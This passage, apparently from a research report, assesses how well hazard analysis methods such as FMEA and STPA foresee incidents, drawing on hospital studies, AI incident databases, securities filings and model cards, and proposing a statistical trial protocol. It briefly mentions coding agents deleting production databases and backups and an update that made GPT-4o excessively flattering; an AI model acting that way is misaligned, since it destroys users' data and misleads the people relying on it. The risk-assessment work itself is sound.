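Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, ran a similar comparison at a British cancer centre. Seven people spent about 30 hours in total on an FMEA of lung radiotherapy and identified 36 ways the treatment process could fail. The centre's staff had reported 38 incidents over two years, and 13 of them matched nothing on the list. Of those 13, six were delays, three were problems with appointment times, two were scans that staff had not taken when due, one was a failure to tell the patient that the aim of treatment had changed, and one was a software fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable.

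The team had mostly discussed what staff might do wrong and paid less attention to what they might fail to do. Shebl's teams similarly overlooked omitted doses. Gilmore and Rowbottom suggest asking what ensures that each step happens. STPA includes a similar question about commands that nobody gives, but neither hospital study used STPA, so we don't know whether it would have helped. A team assessing a coding agent could make the same mistake by listing every harmful command the agent might issue without considering that a backup might never run.

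A third of the incidents is a large share to miss, but the missed incidents were mild. The four failures that Gilmore and Rowbottom added to the list afterwards had severity ratings of only 2 to 4 out of 10. The voluntary reports also gave only a partial view of incidents, since all 38 came from physicists and radiographers and none from doctors.

At a university hospital in Erlangen, Germany, Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, continuously compared an existing FMEA with the problems staff reported. They started by showing 23 failures from the FMEA as buttons on reporting screens around the department. Staff who saw a problem pressed the matching button or opened a new issue. A safety officer then worked backwards from each relevant new issue to the failures that could have caused it.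 A group from several professions reviewed these failures before they joined the list and got their own buttons.

In 15 months, staff submitted 304 reports, from which the Erlangen team added 16 new failures to its list. Unlike Gilmore and Rowbottom's additions, these had risk scores similar to those of the original failures. This may be because the Erlangen team did not add entries for most trivial reports.

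These reports came in after the original analysis, so this is the nearest of the three hospital studies to a test of prediction:

| Study | Events compared with the FMEA | Foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | 22 incidents | 13 (59%) |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | 38 incidents | 25 (66%) |
| Kornek and colleagues | 6 adverse events | 5 (83%) |
| Kornek and colleagues | 31 near misses | 17 (55%) |

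The buttons may have raised the Erlangen figures slightly, because a busy member of staff might press the closest option for a problem that was really new. Two of the researchers, including Kornek, also have a patent pending on part of the software. (Both radiotherapy papers cite an earlier study by Yang and colleagues, but one says that its FMEA missed 13 of 33 incidents and the other that it found 13 of 33. Anyone who wants to use that figure should check the original.)

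Kornek and colleagues also hoped to correct the experts' estimates of how often each failure happens. They had enough reports to correct only one, the estimate for a missing or wrongly labelled organ in the treatment plan. After 10 months of reports, they raised it from "several times a year" to "once a month". They suggest searching routine records for successes in future. A database can show how often a plan was ready on time, but a late plan counts as an incident only if someone reports it. Coding agents usually leave detailed logs, so an AI company could do this more easily than a hospital.

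### When prevention removes the evidence

Twelve of the 23 original failures at Erlangen never appeared in a report. Eight of them were expected to happen once a year or less, so 15 months may have been too short to see them. For the other four, the researchers could not tell whether the safeguards had prevented the failures or staff had not reported them.

This problem affects any comparison between a hazard list and later incidents, because a hazard that someone finds and fixes never becomes an incident. Suppose 30 hazards would cause incidents with a company's coding agent in the first year if the company did nothing, and its analyst's list includes 20 of them. The list's recall is 20/30, or 67%. If the company then fixes 16 of the 20, only four listed hazards cause incidents, along with the 10 that the analyst missed. Recall appears to be 4/14, or 29%, lower than if the company had ignored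 the list.

Supporters of a bad method can make the same argument. They can always say that the hazards on its list would have happened without the safeguards, and incident records alone cannot prove them wrong.

The simulator studies avoided the problem because nobody acted on the predictions. The crews never saw them, and the gauges stayed stuck. A company can do the same with a copy of its agent in a sandbox, where it can switch off a safeguard and see whether the predicted harm follows, which it could not responsibly do with its customers' data.

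Near misses can show that a hazard was real when a safeguard acts late enough to leave a record. Nearly half of Gilmore and Rowbottom's 38 reports were near misses. For a coding agent, a log entry showing that the system refused a delete command would be such evidence. If the company removes the agent's permission to delete and tells it so, the agent may never try, and there will be no refusal to log.

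Another approach is to measure whether the work gets safer after the analysis. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of an FMEA-guided quality-improvement workflow is associated with improved setup accuracy*, compared 63 lung cancer patients treated before a set of FMEA-guided changes with 65 treated afterwards. Staff positioned the later patients more accurately for radiotherapy. Accurate positioning is a better measure than a count of reports, since *Radiation incident learning in multi‐site centers* (2025) warns that the number of incidents does not always reflect outcomes. But other changes at the hospital between the two periods may have contributed to the improvement. Experienced staff might also have suggested some of the FMEA-guided changes, such as breathing coaching, double checks and better ways of holding patients still, without any FMEA.

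## What can AI incident records show about a method?

A company with one coding agent may wait years for enough incidents of its own to test a hazard list the way hospitals have tested FMEA. Public databases describe thousands of AI incidents at other organisations. An entry can show that a hazard is real and that an analyst's list left it out. But most entries cover incidents that journalists happened to report, so they are much weaker evidence of how often a harm occurs or which method would have foreseen the most harm.

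### Three databases

Researchers mostly use three sources: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which has an entry on PocketOS. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes of AIID and the OECD monitor as of about May 2026. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gives a combined figure for AIID and AIAAIC as of September, with entries about the same incident merged.

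| Database | How it selects entries | What counts as an incident | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | People submit reports and editors review them | Alleged harm or near harm that implicates an AI system | 1,460 incidents |
| AIAAIC | People submit reports and editors review them | A sudden public event that causes disruption, loss, an emergency or a crisis | 2,872 incidents together with AIID |
| OECD monitor | Language models classify clusters of news articles | An event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of several listed harms | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |

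Incident databases use different definitions, which can change whether a method gets credit for predicting an event. Suppose a safeguard stops a coding agent from deleting a database, and the story reaches the news. AIID could list it as a near harm. The OECD would probably call it a hazard, its term for something that could plausibly lead to an incident. AIAAIC might leave it out because nothing was disrupted or lost.

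The OECD monitor is the largest of the three, but its raw count is the least reliable. It groups articles in a rolling four-day window, so a lawsuit reported a month after an accident can count as a second incident. It also includes articles about trends that describe no particular event. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for cases in which chatbots had encouraged US users to harm themselves or failed to discourage them. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories. A method that had flagged this hazard would get 77 hits from the raw count but three from the cleaned one.

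Allmendinger and colleagues cleaned the monitor's data more systematically. They used language models to drop reports without actual harm and group records of the same event, which left 6,129 incidents from the monitor. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) excluded the monitor from their study of 499 incidents because the monitor's selection is automatic and its definition is broader.

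### Which incidents go missing

Before an incident enters a database, someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record what happened and report it. The database's maintainers then have to find the report and accept it as within scope. Even if 60% of the incidents that reached each of these six steps got through it, fewer than 5% of all incidents would enter the database.

Other industries record some events much more completely. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft in the United States reach the aviation regulator's reporting systems. Several groups of aviation staff report these collisions, and each group's reports fill gaps in the others'. AIID depends on a much smaller group. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 123 named contributors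 sent in 84% of its submissions, mostly after coming across an article.

AI incident databases are more likely to record sudden, dramatic harms to people whom English-language media cover. Mengesha and colleagues contrast a chatbot whose shocking reply goes viral in the United States with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. The scoring model may do more damage, but no single applicant can see the pattern, and the lender may replace the model before anyone describes the problem. Li and colleagues point out that harms without a single triggering event, such as the gradual loss of critical thinking or damage to the climate, are unlikely to appear at all. They also suspect that the databases contain too many deepfake impersonations, which make good stories, and too few problems that developers find during testing, which nobody has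 to publish.

The databases could still be used to compare methods if every kind of incident were equally likely to go unreported, because each method's measured recall would be about right. The comparison becomes unreliable when some kinds are more likely to go unreported than others. For example, AI systems might cause 50 sudden incidents and 50 slow ones, but the databases might record 30 of the sudden ones and only five of the slow ones.

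| Method (invented figures) | Sudden incidents foreseen | Slow incidents foreseen | True recall | Recall measured on the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 50% | 71% |
| B | 40% | 80% | 60% | 46% |

Biased incident records can make method A look much better than method B even when B is better. FRAM, whose supporters value it for showing how ordinary variation builds up over time, could easily be underrated in this way. A larger database with the same bias would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

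Incident databases also do not record how much people use each system, so their counts cannot give a rate of incidents per use. Mengesha and colleagues show why this matters by estimating both how often US users turned to chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and how often the chatbots responded badly.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
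| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

Total harm rose while the risk per conversation fell by almost half. These estimates are rough because Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. When they allowed for plausible errors, they found only a 59% probability that use was growing while harm per use was falling. But a count of news stories could not have separated the two trends. Likewise, nobody can use incident databases to check a quantitative model's estimate that one agent task in 2,000 ends in a destroyed database, because they don't record the total number of tasks.

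### How consistently people code incidents

To compare incidents with a hazard list, someone has to decide what kind of harm each incident involved, how serious it was and what went wrong. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small pilot study of how well experts agree on such decisions. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately read the reports on 10 AIID incidents. They assigned each incident a risk level under the EU AI Act and rated its severity for 10 kinds of harm, which gave 100 pairs of severity ratings.

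MIT measured agreement with a quadratic weighted kappa, which treats a near miss more leniently than a large disagreement:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average squared gap between the two reviewers' ratings, and $D_e$ is the average squared gap expected if their ratings were paired at random. Because the gaps are squared, a two-level disagreement counts four times as much as a one-level one. The reviewers' agreement score was 0.56 for EU risk level and 0.31 for severity. The severity score means that their average squared gap was 69% of the gap expected by chance.

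Other studies report higher agreement. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 incidents involving children and checked agreement on 150 of them before the coders resolved their disagreements. Allmendinger and colleagues used language models to code their incidents, then compared the results with a person's coding and a second model's.

| Study | Coders | What they coded | Agreement |
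|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Two experts | Severity of harm | 0.31 |
| MIT | Two experts | EU risk level | 0.56 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Two researchers | Category of harm | 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Two researchers | Main failure behind the harm | 0.67 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Two researchers | Whether to flag a plausible worst case | 0.58 |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | A language model and a person | All labels together | 0.92 |
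| Allmendinger and colleagues | Two language models | Type of risk | 0.88–0.90 |

(The studies used different statistics, but on all of them 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.)

Much of the difference probably comes from the questions coders had to answer. A news story usually makes clear that a deepfake video was used for fraud, but coders have to judge how badly the fraud hurt its victims, often from a report that doesn't give the amount lost. Similarly, Jiao and colleagues found that their coders disagreed most where categories overlap, for example on whether someone had used a system improperly or maliciously.

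The coders also prepared differently. Jiao and colleagues tested their codebook on some of the incidents and revised it before the main coding. Allmendinger and colleagues wrote detailed rules for borderline cases and required a quotation to support every label. MIT's reviewers worked from the same instructions as its language model. MIT thinks that differences in the reviewers' experience and gaps in the incident reports added to the disagreement.

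The two highest figures in the table also do not measure agreement between people. Allmendinger and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which come from the same company and may make the same mistakes. The score of 0.92 against a person is more reassuring, but it combines easy labels, such as which company provided the system, with harder ones.

MIT's figures are also very uncertain. The kappa for EU risk level is based on only 10 ratings, so changing one or two could change it substantially. The low score for severity is still a concern for anyone who wants to test methods only on serious incidents, since two experts might select different incidents. A test that credits a method only for predicting the right cause would depend on failure codes, and Jiao and colleagues treat their own findings about those codes as provisional.

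Language models can make coding more consistent without making it more accurate. After MIT revised the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6's labels agreed with the experts' final joint labels at least as well as the experts' original labels had agreed with each other. But MIT tested the revised instructions on the same 10 incidents it had used to revise them, and it plans to keep a separate set for later checks.

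### Company filings and 1,901 incidents

Allmendinger and colleagues compared risks that companies had named with incidents that happened later. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The researchers collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in AI incidents, and assigned the incidents and the risks in the filings to the 24 risk types in the MIT AI Risk Repository. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from before and after the event.

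| | Next filing names the risk type | Next filing does not |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier filing named the risk type | 845 (44.5%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Earlier filing did not | 99 (5.2%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Half the incidents were of a type that the company did not name in its filings before or after the incident. In one, a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent in 2018, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon named no AI harm in either set of filings.

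Coverage varied greatly with the kind of harm. Companies named the risk type in their filings for 67% of system failures, which include errors, breakdowns and successful attacks on AI systems. They did so for 2% of social system harms, such as disinformation, damage to the news media and concentration of power. These percentages include risks that companies named only after the incident. Counting only filings made before the incident, which is the fairer test of foresight, lowers them to 62% and 1%.

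### How the matching rule changes the result

All these figures depend on how closely a warning has to match an incident. Allmendinger and colleagues repeated the comparison with two looser rules, one based on the repository's seven broad domains and one that accepted a warning about any AI harm.

| What counts as a match | All incidents missed | System failures missed | Social system harms missed |
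|---|---|---|---|
| The same one of 24 risk types | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| The same one of seven domains | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm | 26% | 20% | 33% |

The broad domains raise coverage of social system harms the most because they group these harms with risks that companies do mention. For example, harm to the information ecosystem is in the same domain as false or misleading information. A company that warns investors about inaccurate chatbot answers therefore gets credit for covering the harm when its search engine cuts readers off from independent news sites. Social system harms remain the worst covered under every rule, but the gap between them and system failures shrinks from 65 percentage points to 13.

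A stricter rule would move the figures the other way. Two language models were used to check 94 of the incidents that earlier filings had covered, and each classified the company's warning as describing the right kind of harm in 89 of them. But many of those warnings were very general. Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" was counted as a warning about Bing Chat's false statements. Tesla's warning was more specific. It had said that its vehicles would be involved in fatal accidents, and one of its cars later hit five police officers while on Autopilot.

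Of the 94 warnings, one model classified 46 as specific to that kind of system or use, and the other classified 51. If the sample is typical and only specific warnings count, the share of missed incidents rises from 50% to between 70% and 73%. The same filings and incidents can therefore give a miss rate from 26% to 73%. A safety team matching its own hazard list to incidents would face the same choice about what to count as a warning.

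Allmendinger and colleagues also found that, under their main rule, the share of missed incidents fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies also began listing many more risks, so the fall may not reflect better foresight. The share of companies that named any AI harm rose from 13% at the end of 2022 to 57% in the third quarter of 2026. Companies had experienced an incident of the same type in the previous year for only 6% of the risk types they added.

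A company that named all 24 types would never miss an incident, and the study has no measure of precision to correct for this. Allmendinger and colleagues cite cybersecurity research showing that warnings can lose their predictive value. Companies that disclosed cyber risks used to be more likely to suffer a breach later, but the link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to disclose these risks regardless of their exposure.

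The researchers checked whether the length of the lists could explain the neglect of social harms by randomly shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year, 1,000 times. In the real data, earlier filings covered 62% of system failures and 1% of social system harms, compared with 54% and 29% on average after shuffling. Companies therefore seem to leave out social harms in particular. The overall share covered stayed at 45%, but it could hardly have changed, because the shuffle keeps each company's incident types and nearly the same filings. It is therefore not evidence for or against companies' general ability to foresee incidents.

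The companies' analysts may have recognized the hazards without disclosing them. For example, Amazon's engineers may have known that robots could puncture cans, and its lawyers may have decided that investors did not need to hear about it. The sample is also unusual, because five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents and it excludes private companies such as OpenAI. Malicious use makes up 43% of all the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected but only 8% of the matched ones, often because nobody had identified a company behind the system.

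### Model cards, research frameworks and fraud

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares 869 incidents from AIID with the risks that developers and researchers write about. The developers' risks came from model cards, the documents that accompany AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face. The researchers' risks were the 967 then in the MIT AI Risk Repository, drawn from 43 published frameworks.

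| Category | Share of risks in model cards | Share of risks in research frameworks | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents, and Rao and colleagues concluded that both groups had neglected them. Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44% of the risks they mentioned) and system failures (37%), which account for about half the incidents. But a developer who tests a model alone will see its wrong answers and may never think of someone using it to impersonate a victim's relative.

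The evidence is much stronger for developers than for researchers. Rao and colleagues used a language model to classify the incidents, while people had classified the research risks. When they tried the model on the research risks, it classified 32 as malicious use that people had put in other categories. Those 32 are about 3% of the repository, so a difference in coding could explain part of the five-point gap between 17% and 22%, but it is too small to explain the gap between 4% and 22%.

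Even for developers, recall can be high when a risk makes up only a small share of a list, because a list of 100 hazards needs just one entry on fraud to cover fraud. The shares for model cards also count copied text every time it appears, so one popular model's risk section can affect them a lot. The cards date from July 2024, when most of the incidents had already happened, so the comparison could not test prediction.

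The researchers' preference for slow social harms may prove justified. Rao and colleagues call it forward-looking because such harms take longer to appear and get less news coverage. If they are right, the 4% in the last column partly reflects gaps in the database.

The choice of document matters too. In the securities filings, fraud was one of the better covered risks, with 42% of incidents missed, compared with 50% overall. An investor and someone choosing a model on Hugging Face would therefore get different impressions of how seriously AI developers take fraud. (The two studies share an author, Daniele Quercia, and use versions of the same risk categories, so they are not fully independent.)

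Neither study shows whether the software team should use STPA or FMEA. Both compare incidents with published lists and disclosures, but they do not record which method, if any, produced the lists or disclosures. Of the 64,116 model cards with a section on risk, 52,983 had kept the blank template, which involves no analysis. To judge a method by the incidents it missed, you would need to know that someone had used it, how well they had used it, and that they had published everything they found.

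### What a full investigation adds

News reports usually describe what happened without explaining why. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they often could not infer causes from the reports they had, and Jiao and colleagues avoid causal claims altogether. Companies seldom provide the missing explanation. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that since AIID began collecting public responses from developers and deployers, only 5.8% of new incidents had one.

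Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what an investigator needs to explain an agent's behaviour:

- Activity logs, including the user's prompts, the agent's written reasoning and its actions.
- Documentation of the system and access to it, including how the developer trained the model and what standing instructions it had.
- Information about the agent's tools, such as their permissions, faults and security weaknesses.

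Incident records can show that a safety team predicted the right harm for the wrong reason. If the team had expected an attacker to make its agent delete the production database, a news report of the deletion would seem to confirm the prediction, but the logs might show that the agent mistook the production database for a test copy. Investigators could then rerun the task in a sandbox, first with the two databases clearly labelled and then without the agent's permission to delete, to see which change prevents the deletion. Without the logs, they would not know which task to rerun or what to change.

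Official investigations of transport accidents can reveal much more. Richards and colleagues describe a 2022 study of the first pedestrian death in a collision with an autonomous vehicle, the same Uber crash that practitioners analysed in the reliability study. The official investigators' public reports were detailed enough for the study's author to identify 24 sources of risk, from the technology to the company's organisation and culture. An analyst could check a method's hazard list against each of the 24 to see whether the method had found only the immediate failure or also the conditions behind it.

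Full access to records does not guarantee a clear answer. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, OpenAI had all its own records but could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had caused the problem in combination. Investigators can also disagree about the same evidence, as those practitioners did. Even a thorough investigation covers only one event, so a method that identified the event's causes in advance may have done so by chance.

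## How should a fair test of competing methods be designed?

Nobody appears to have run competing risk assessment methods on the same AI system and then compared the hazard lists with later incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues came closest by comparing dated securities filings with AI incidents, but they could not tell which methods, if any, the companies had used. The protocol below is a proposed direct test that combines features of the studies in earlier sections. Nobody has tried it as a whole.

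The software company could not run this test alone, because the test needs dozens of analysts and more incidents than one coding agent is likely to cause. A research institute could organise it with a group of companies that use similar agents.

### The protocol

1. The organisers write one description of a coding agent and its surroundings, including the model version, permissions, backups and the people who approve changes. They freeze it on a cut-off date and give every team the same description and the same sandbox copy.
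2. They put analysts into pairs and assign the pairs to methods at random, with at least eight pairs per method. Each pair trains until it passes a standard exercise, then has five working days.
3. Eight more pairs get the same description and the same five days, but no method. They brainstorm.
4. Every pair submits a ranked list of hazards by the same deadline. Each entry names a cause, an event and a harm. An outside body stores the lists with a time stamp.
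5. For two years, the organisers collect incidents and near misses from all the companies whose agents fit the description.
6. Two coders, who do not know which method produced which entry, compare each incident with each list. They follow a matching rule that the organisers published before the deadline.
7. The organisers report recall, precision, severity-weighted recall and hours spent for every pair, then the averages for each method.

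With STPA, FMEA and brainstorming, this takes 24 pairs and 240 person-days, plus training.

The time limit matters because analysts who have longer usually find more. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) compared a healthcare version of FMEA with the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), a guided form of brainstorming, at a clinic for patients on blood thinners. Two groups of five staff, matched by occupation, worked with the same facilitators and the same diagram of the clinic's tasks. The FMEA group listed 72 risks in six hours, including lunch, and the SWIFT group listed 61 in two. The SWIFT group therefore listed more than twice as many risks per hour, but it is unknown which group would have listed more in equal time. Each method also missed more than half of the risks the other found.

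The brainstorming pairs show whether a method adds anything to the analysts' own ability. Without them, if STPA and FMEA both reached 50% recall, the organisers would not know whether the methods had worked well or whether two attentive people would have done the same without either method. A checklist copied from last year's incidents would be another useful baseline, and it takes little effort to make.

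Sealing the lists for two years creates an ethical problem if a pair finds a hazard that could seriously hurt someone. The organisers should tell the companies about every severe hazard immediately, whichever method found it, and record what each company changes. They can test the hazard in a sandbox that still has the old settings, so that a successful fix does not count against the method that found the hazard.

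### Deciding what matches

The organisers need a rule for what counts as one incident. For its news dataset, *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) treats an article as describing an incident only if it identifies a main actor, a type of incident, an AI system, and a time or place. This excludes general articles about the dangers of AI agents. The organisers also have to merge reports of the same event into one record. The 869 incidents that Rao and colleagues took from the AI Incident Database came from 4,406 media reports, or about five each.

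The test should date each incident from when the harm began, because a team may already have heard of an incident that started before the cut-off but reached the news later. Start dates are often missing. Allmendinger and colleagues had to use the database's own date for 865 of their 1,901 incidents, although their results were much the same with either date. Companies that join the trial could agree to supply start dates and logs.

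A phrase like "unsafe control action" reveals that an entry came from STPA, so to blind the coders, an editor can first rewrite every entry as a plain sentence with a cause, an event and a harm. Coders will still disagree. In the study by Potts and colleagues, two researchers separately matched the clinic's two lists, and their kappa was only 0.48. Both had found partial matches. For example, one list included a failure to identify patients' special requirements, while the other mentioned only their transport needs. The researchers added a category for partial matches and settled the remaining disagreements by discussion.

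For the coding agent, an entry might predict the right harm but give the wrong cause. The organisers should decide beforehand whether such partial matches count, and publish the results with and without them.

Severity-weighted recall gives more credit for anticipating worse incidents. In this invented example, managers decided to count a serious incident as 10 minor ones and a severe incident as 100.

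| Incidents (invented figures) | Weight of each | Method A anticipates | Method B anticipates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minor | 1 | 56 | 43 |
| 9 serious | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 severe | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Recall | | 60% | 50% |
| Severity-weighted recall | | 34.3% | 72.5% |

Method A anticipates more incidents, but B scores much higher when incidents are weighted by severity. Most of B's lead comes from one incident, without which the weighted scores would be 53% for A and 57% for B. The organisers should publish the incident counts in each row so that readers can see when a large difference rests on little evidence.

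### Why an unmatched hazard is not yet a false alarm

Suppose a real hazard causes an incident once every ten years, on average, across all the companies in the trial. The chance of at least one incident within two years is $1 - e^{-0.2}$, or about 18%. After two years, more than four fifths of such hazards would look like false alarms, and a method that specialises in rare hazards would score poorly on precision even if every hazard it listed were real.

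*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) describes an earlier study by Suokas, who measured what share of the hazards in accident reports a method had found. For HAZOP, it was 71%. Collecting accident reports for longer helps, but Caseley et al. point out that even when a system has gone out of service, its accidents may not have revealed all its hazards.

The organisers can estimate precision better by sandbox testing a random sample of the unmatched entries. Suppose a list has 80 entries and 30 match an incident, which gives a precision of 38% if only those are counted. If the organisers test 20 of the other 50 and can produce the harm in 12 cases, about 30 of the 50 are probably real, and precision rises to about 75%. The remaining entries stay open unless someone can show that the harm is impossible, for instance because the agent has no access to the system.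 Sandbox testing works for harms such as a deleted table but not for hazards that depend on months of careless human review, so it will still underestimate the precision of methods that find many of those.

### How many incidents?

Suppose the trial collects 100 incidents. One STPA list (A) anticipates 60 of them and one FMEA list (B) anticipates 50.

| | B anticipates | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
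| A anticipates | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| A misses | 15 | 25 | 40 |

The 60 incidents that both lists anticipate or both miss do not help to separate them. That leaves 40. If the lists were equally good, each of these 40 would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a coin. The exact paired test, also called the exact McNemar test, gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 25 to 15 in either direction:

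$$p = 2\sum_{k=25}^{40} \binom{40}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{40} \approx 0.15$$

Two equally good lists would therefore differ by this much about one time in seven. With 400 incidents in the same proportions, the split would be 100 to 60 and $p$ about 0.002, so a difference this large would rarely arise by chance.

Like Cooke's calibration score, this test assumes independent data. If 40 of the 100 incidents come from one faulty release of a popular agent, they provide about as much evidence as a single incident. The organisers should group incidents by cause and repeat the test, counting each group once.

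### How many teams?

Even a $p$ of 0.002 would not show whether the difference came from the method or from the pair that used it, and collecting more incidents would only make the comparison of the same two lists more precise.

Suppose that pairs trained in the same method differ in recall by a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Two methods that are equally good, with one pair each, would then typically come out $10\sqrt{2}$, or about 14, points apart. That is more than the 10-point gap between A and B. With $k$ pairs per method, the typical error in the difference between the averages is

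$$10\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

points, which is 5 points for eight pairs. A trial of that size has about an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 15 points at the usual 5% level. For a gap of 10 points, it would need about 17 pairs per method.

Very small trials can't produce convincing results. A permutation test compares the observed gap between methods with the gaps produced by reshuffling the method labels among the pairs. With three pairs per method, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so even if all three STPA pairs beat all three FMEA pairs, the two-sided $p$ is 2/20, or 0.10. With four pairs per method, the lowest possible value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

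The organisers would need fewer analysts if each pair used several methods, each on a different system, as in the Stuttgart experiment with students. But a pair that has spent a week on STPA may keep asking STPA questions when it moves on to FMEA, so the organisers should vary the order of the methods between pairs. They should also name the main comparison in advance, because if they compare every method with every other, at least one difference could easily look significant by chance.

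### Estimating what every team missed

Capture-recapture can estimate the number of undiscovered hazards as soon as the teams' lists arrive. Biologists use it to count animals by tagging and releasing some, catching a second batch, and checking what share of that batch has tags. Here, the hazards on one team's list are the tagged animals, and those on another team's list are the second batch.

Suppose one team finds 30 hazards and another finds 24, with 12 on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30 hazards, or 40%. If it found 40% of all hazards, the total is 24/0.4, or 60:

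$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{30 \times 24}{12} = 60$$

The two teams have found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different hazards between them, out of an estimated 60, so about 18 remain unseen. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small counts, gives a total of 58.6. With numbers this small, the usual 95% interval for the total runs from about 42 to 75, so the number of unseen hazards could be anywhere from zero to more than 30.

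The bigger problem is that teams can share blind spots. Suppose the system really has 100 hazards, and 40 of them are of a kind that FMEA analysts never consider. If two FMEA teams find half and two fifths of the other 60, they would again find 30 and 24 hazards, with 12 in common. The estimate would still be 60, although 58 hazards were unseen instead of 18. A milder underestimate occurs whenever some hazards are more obvious than others, because both teams find the obvious ones and the overlap is too large. Comparing an FMEA team with an STPA team could make the estimate too high, because the overlap is too small if each team looks where the other does not.

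The estimate also depends on how accurately coders match hazards. If they recognise only 8 of the 12 shared hazards, it rises to 90. If they match too loosely and count 18 as shared, it falls to 40.

Caseley and colleagues applied the formula to two contractors competing to supply the same equipment to the UK Ministry of Defence. Halfway through the assessment phase, the contractors had 45 and 33 hazards, with 22 in common. The formula gave an estimated total of 67.5, of which they had together found 56. By the end they had 40 and 41, with 35 in common, and the estimated total was 46.9, of which they had found 46.

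Caseley and colleagues suggest that the hazard identification had matured, which is plausible, but some of the apparent progress may have come from a more generous auditor or from the contractors merging entries. A different auditor did the second matching without seeing the first auditor's results, and the estimated total fell by about 20 hazards. The two designs also differed, so some hazards may have belonged to only one of them. Even when the auditor matched two hazards, the contractors gave them the same severity in only 23 of 35 cases.

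Checks against a known total are uncommon. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation*, noted that few studies of software inspection had compared the estimated number of remaining defects with the true number. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, made such a comparison for AI agents, although it counted their actions rather than hazards. Theodoro replayed agents' sessions while shutting down parts of the logging system, then estimated the number of actions from several incomplete logs. The 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs, or 269 of 300 if the 23 excluded runs are counted as failures.

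In simulations, Theodoro also found that the method can fail without warning. When he made log entries a fifth more likely to be lost for actions that another record could not show, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time and was barely wider than before. On one set of tasks, matching records by what the action did, instead of by an exact identification number, lowered the success rate from 95% to 40%. Hazards have no identification numbers, so counting them depends on this weaker kind of matching.

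Capture-recapture is still useful as a warning. If two teams' lists hardly overlap, many hazards probably remain unfound. A large overlap is weaker evidence that few remain, especially if the teams had the same training. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for suitable estimates in software inspection at four inspectors, a number the proposed trial would easily exceed.

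### Testing on incidents that have already happened

A two-year wait is a serious drawback when the agents may be obsolete by the end. The organisers could instead run a retrospective test, in which teams analyse a system as it stood in the past and coders compare the teams' lists with what has happened since. Such a test takes weeks and can use incidents for which investigators have already established the cause.

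The analysts may already know what went wrong. Anyone who has read about PocketOS will find it easy to "foresee" that a coding agent could delete a database and its backups, and will probably overestimate how obvious this was beforehand. Asking people to forget what they know is unlikely to work. It is safer to recruit analysts who have not heard of the incidents and to use systems that received little publicity.

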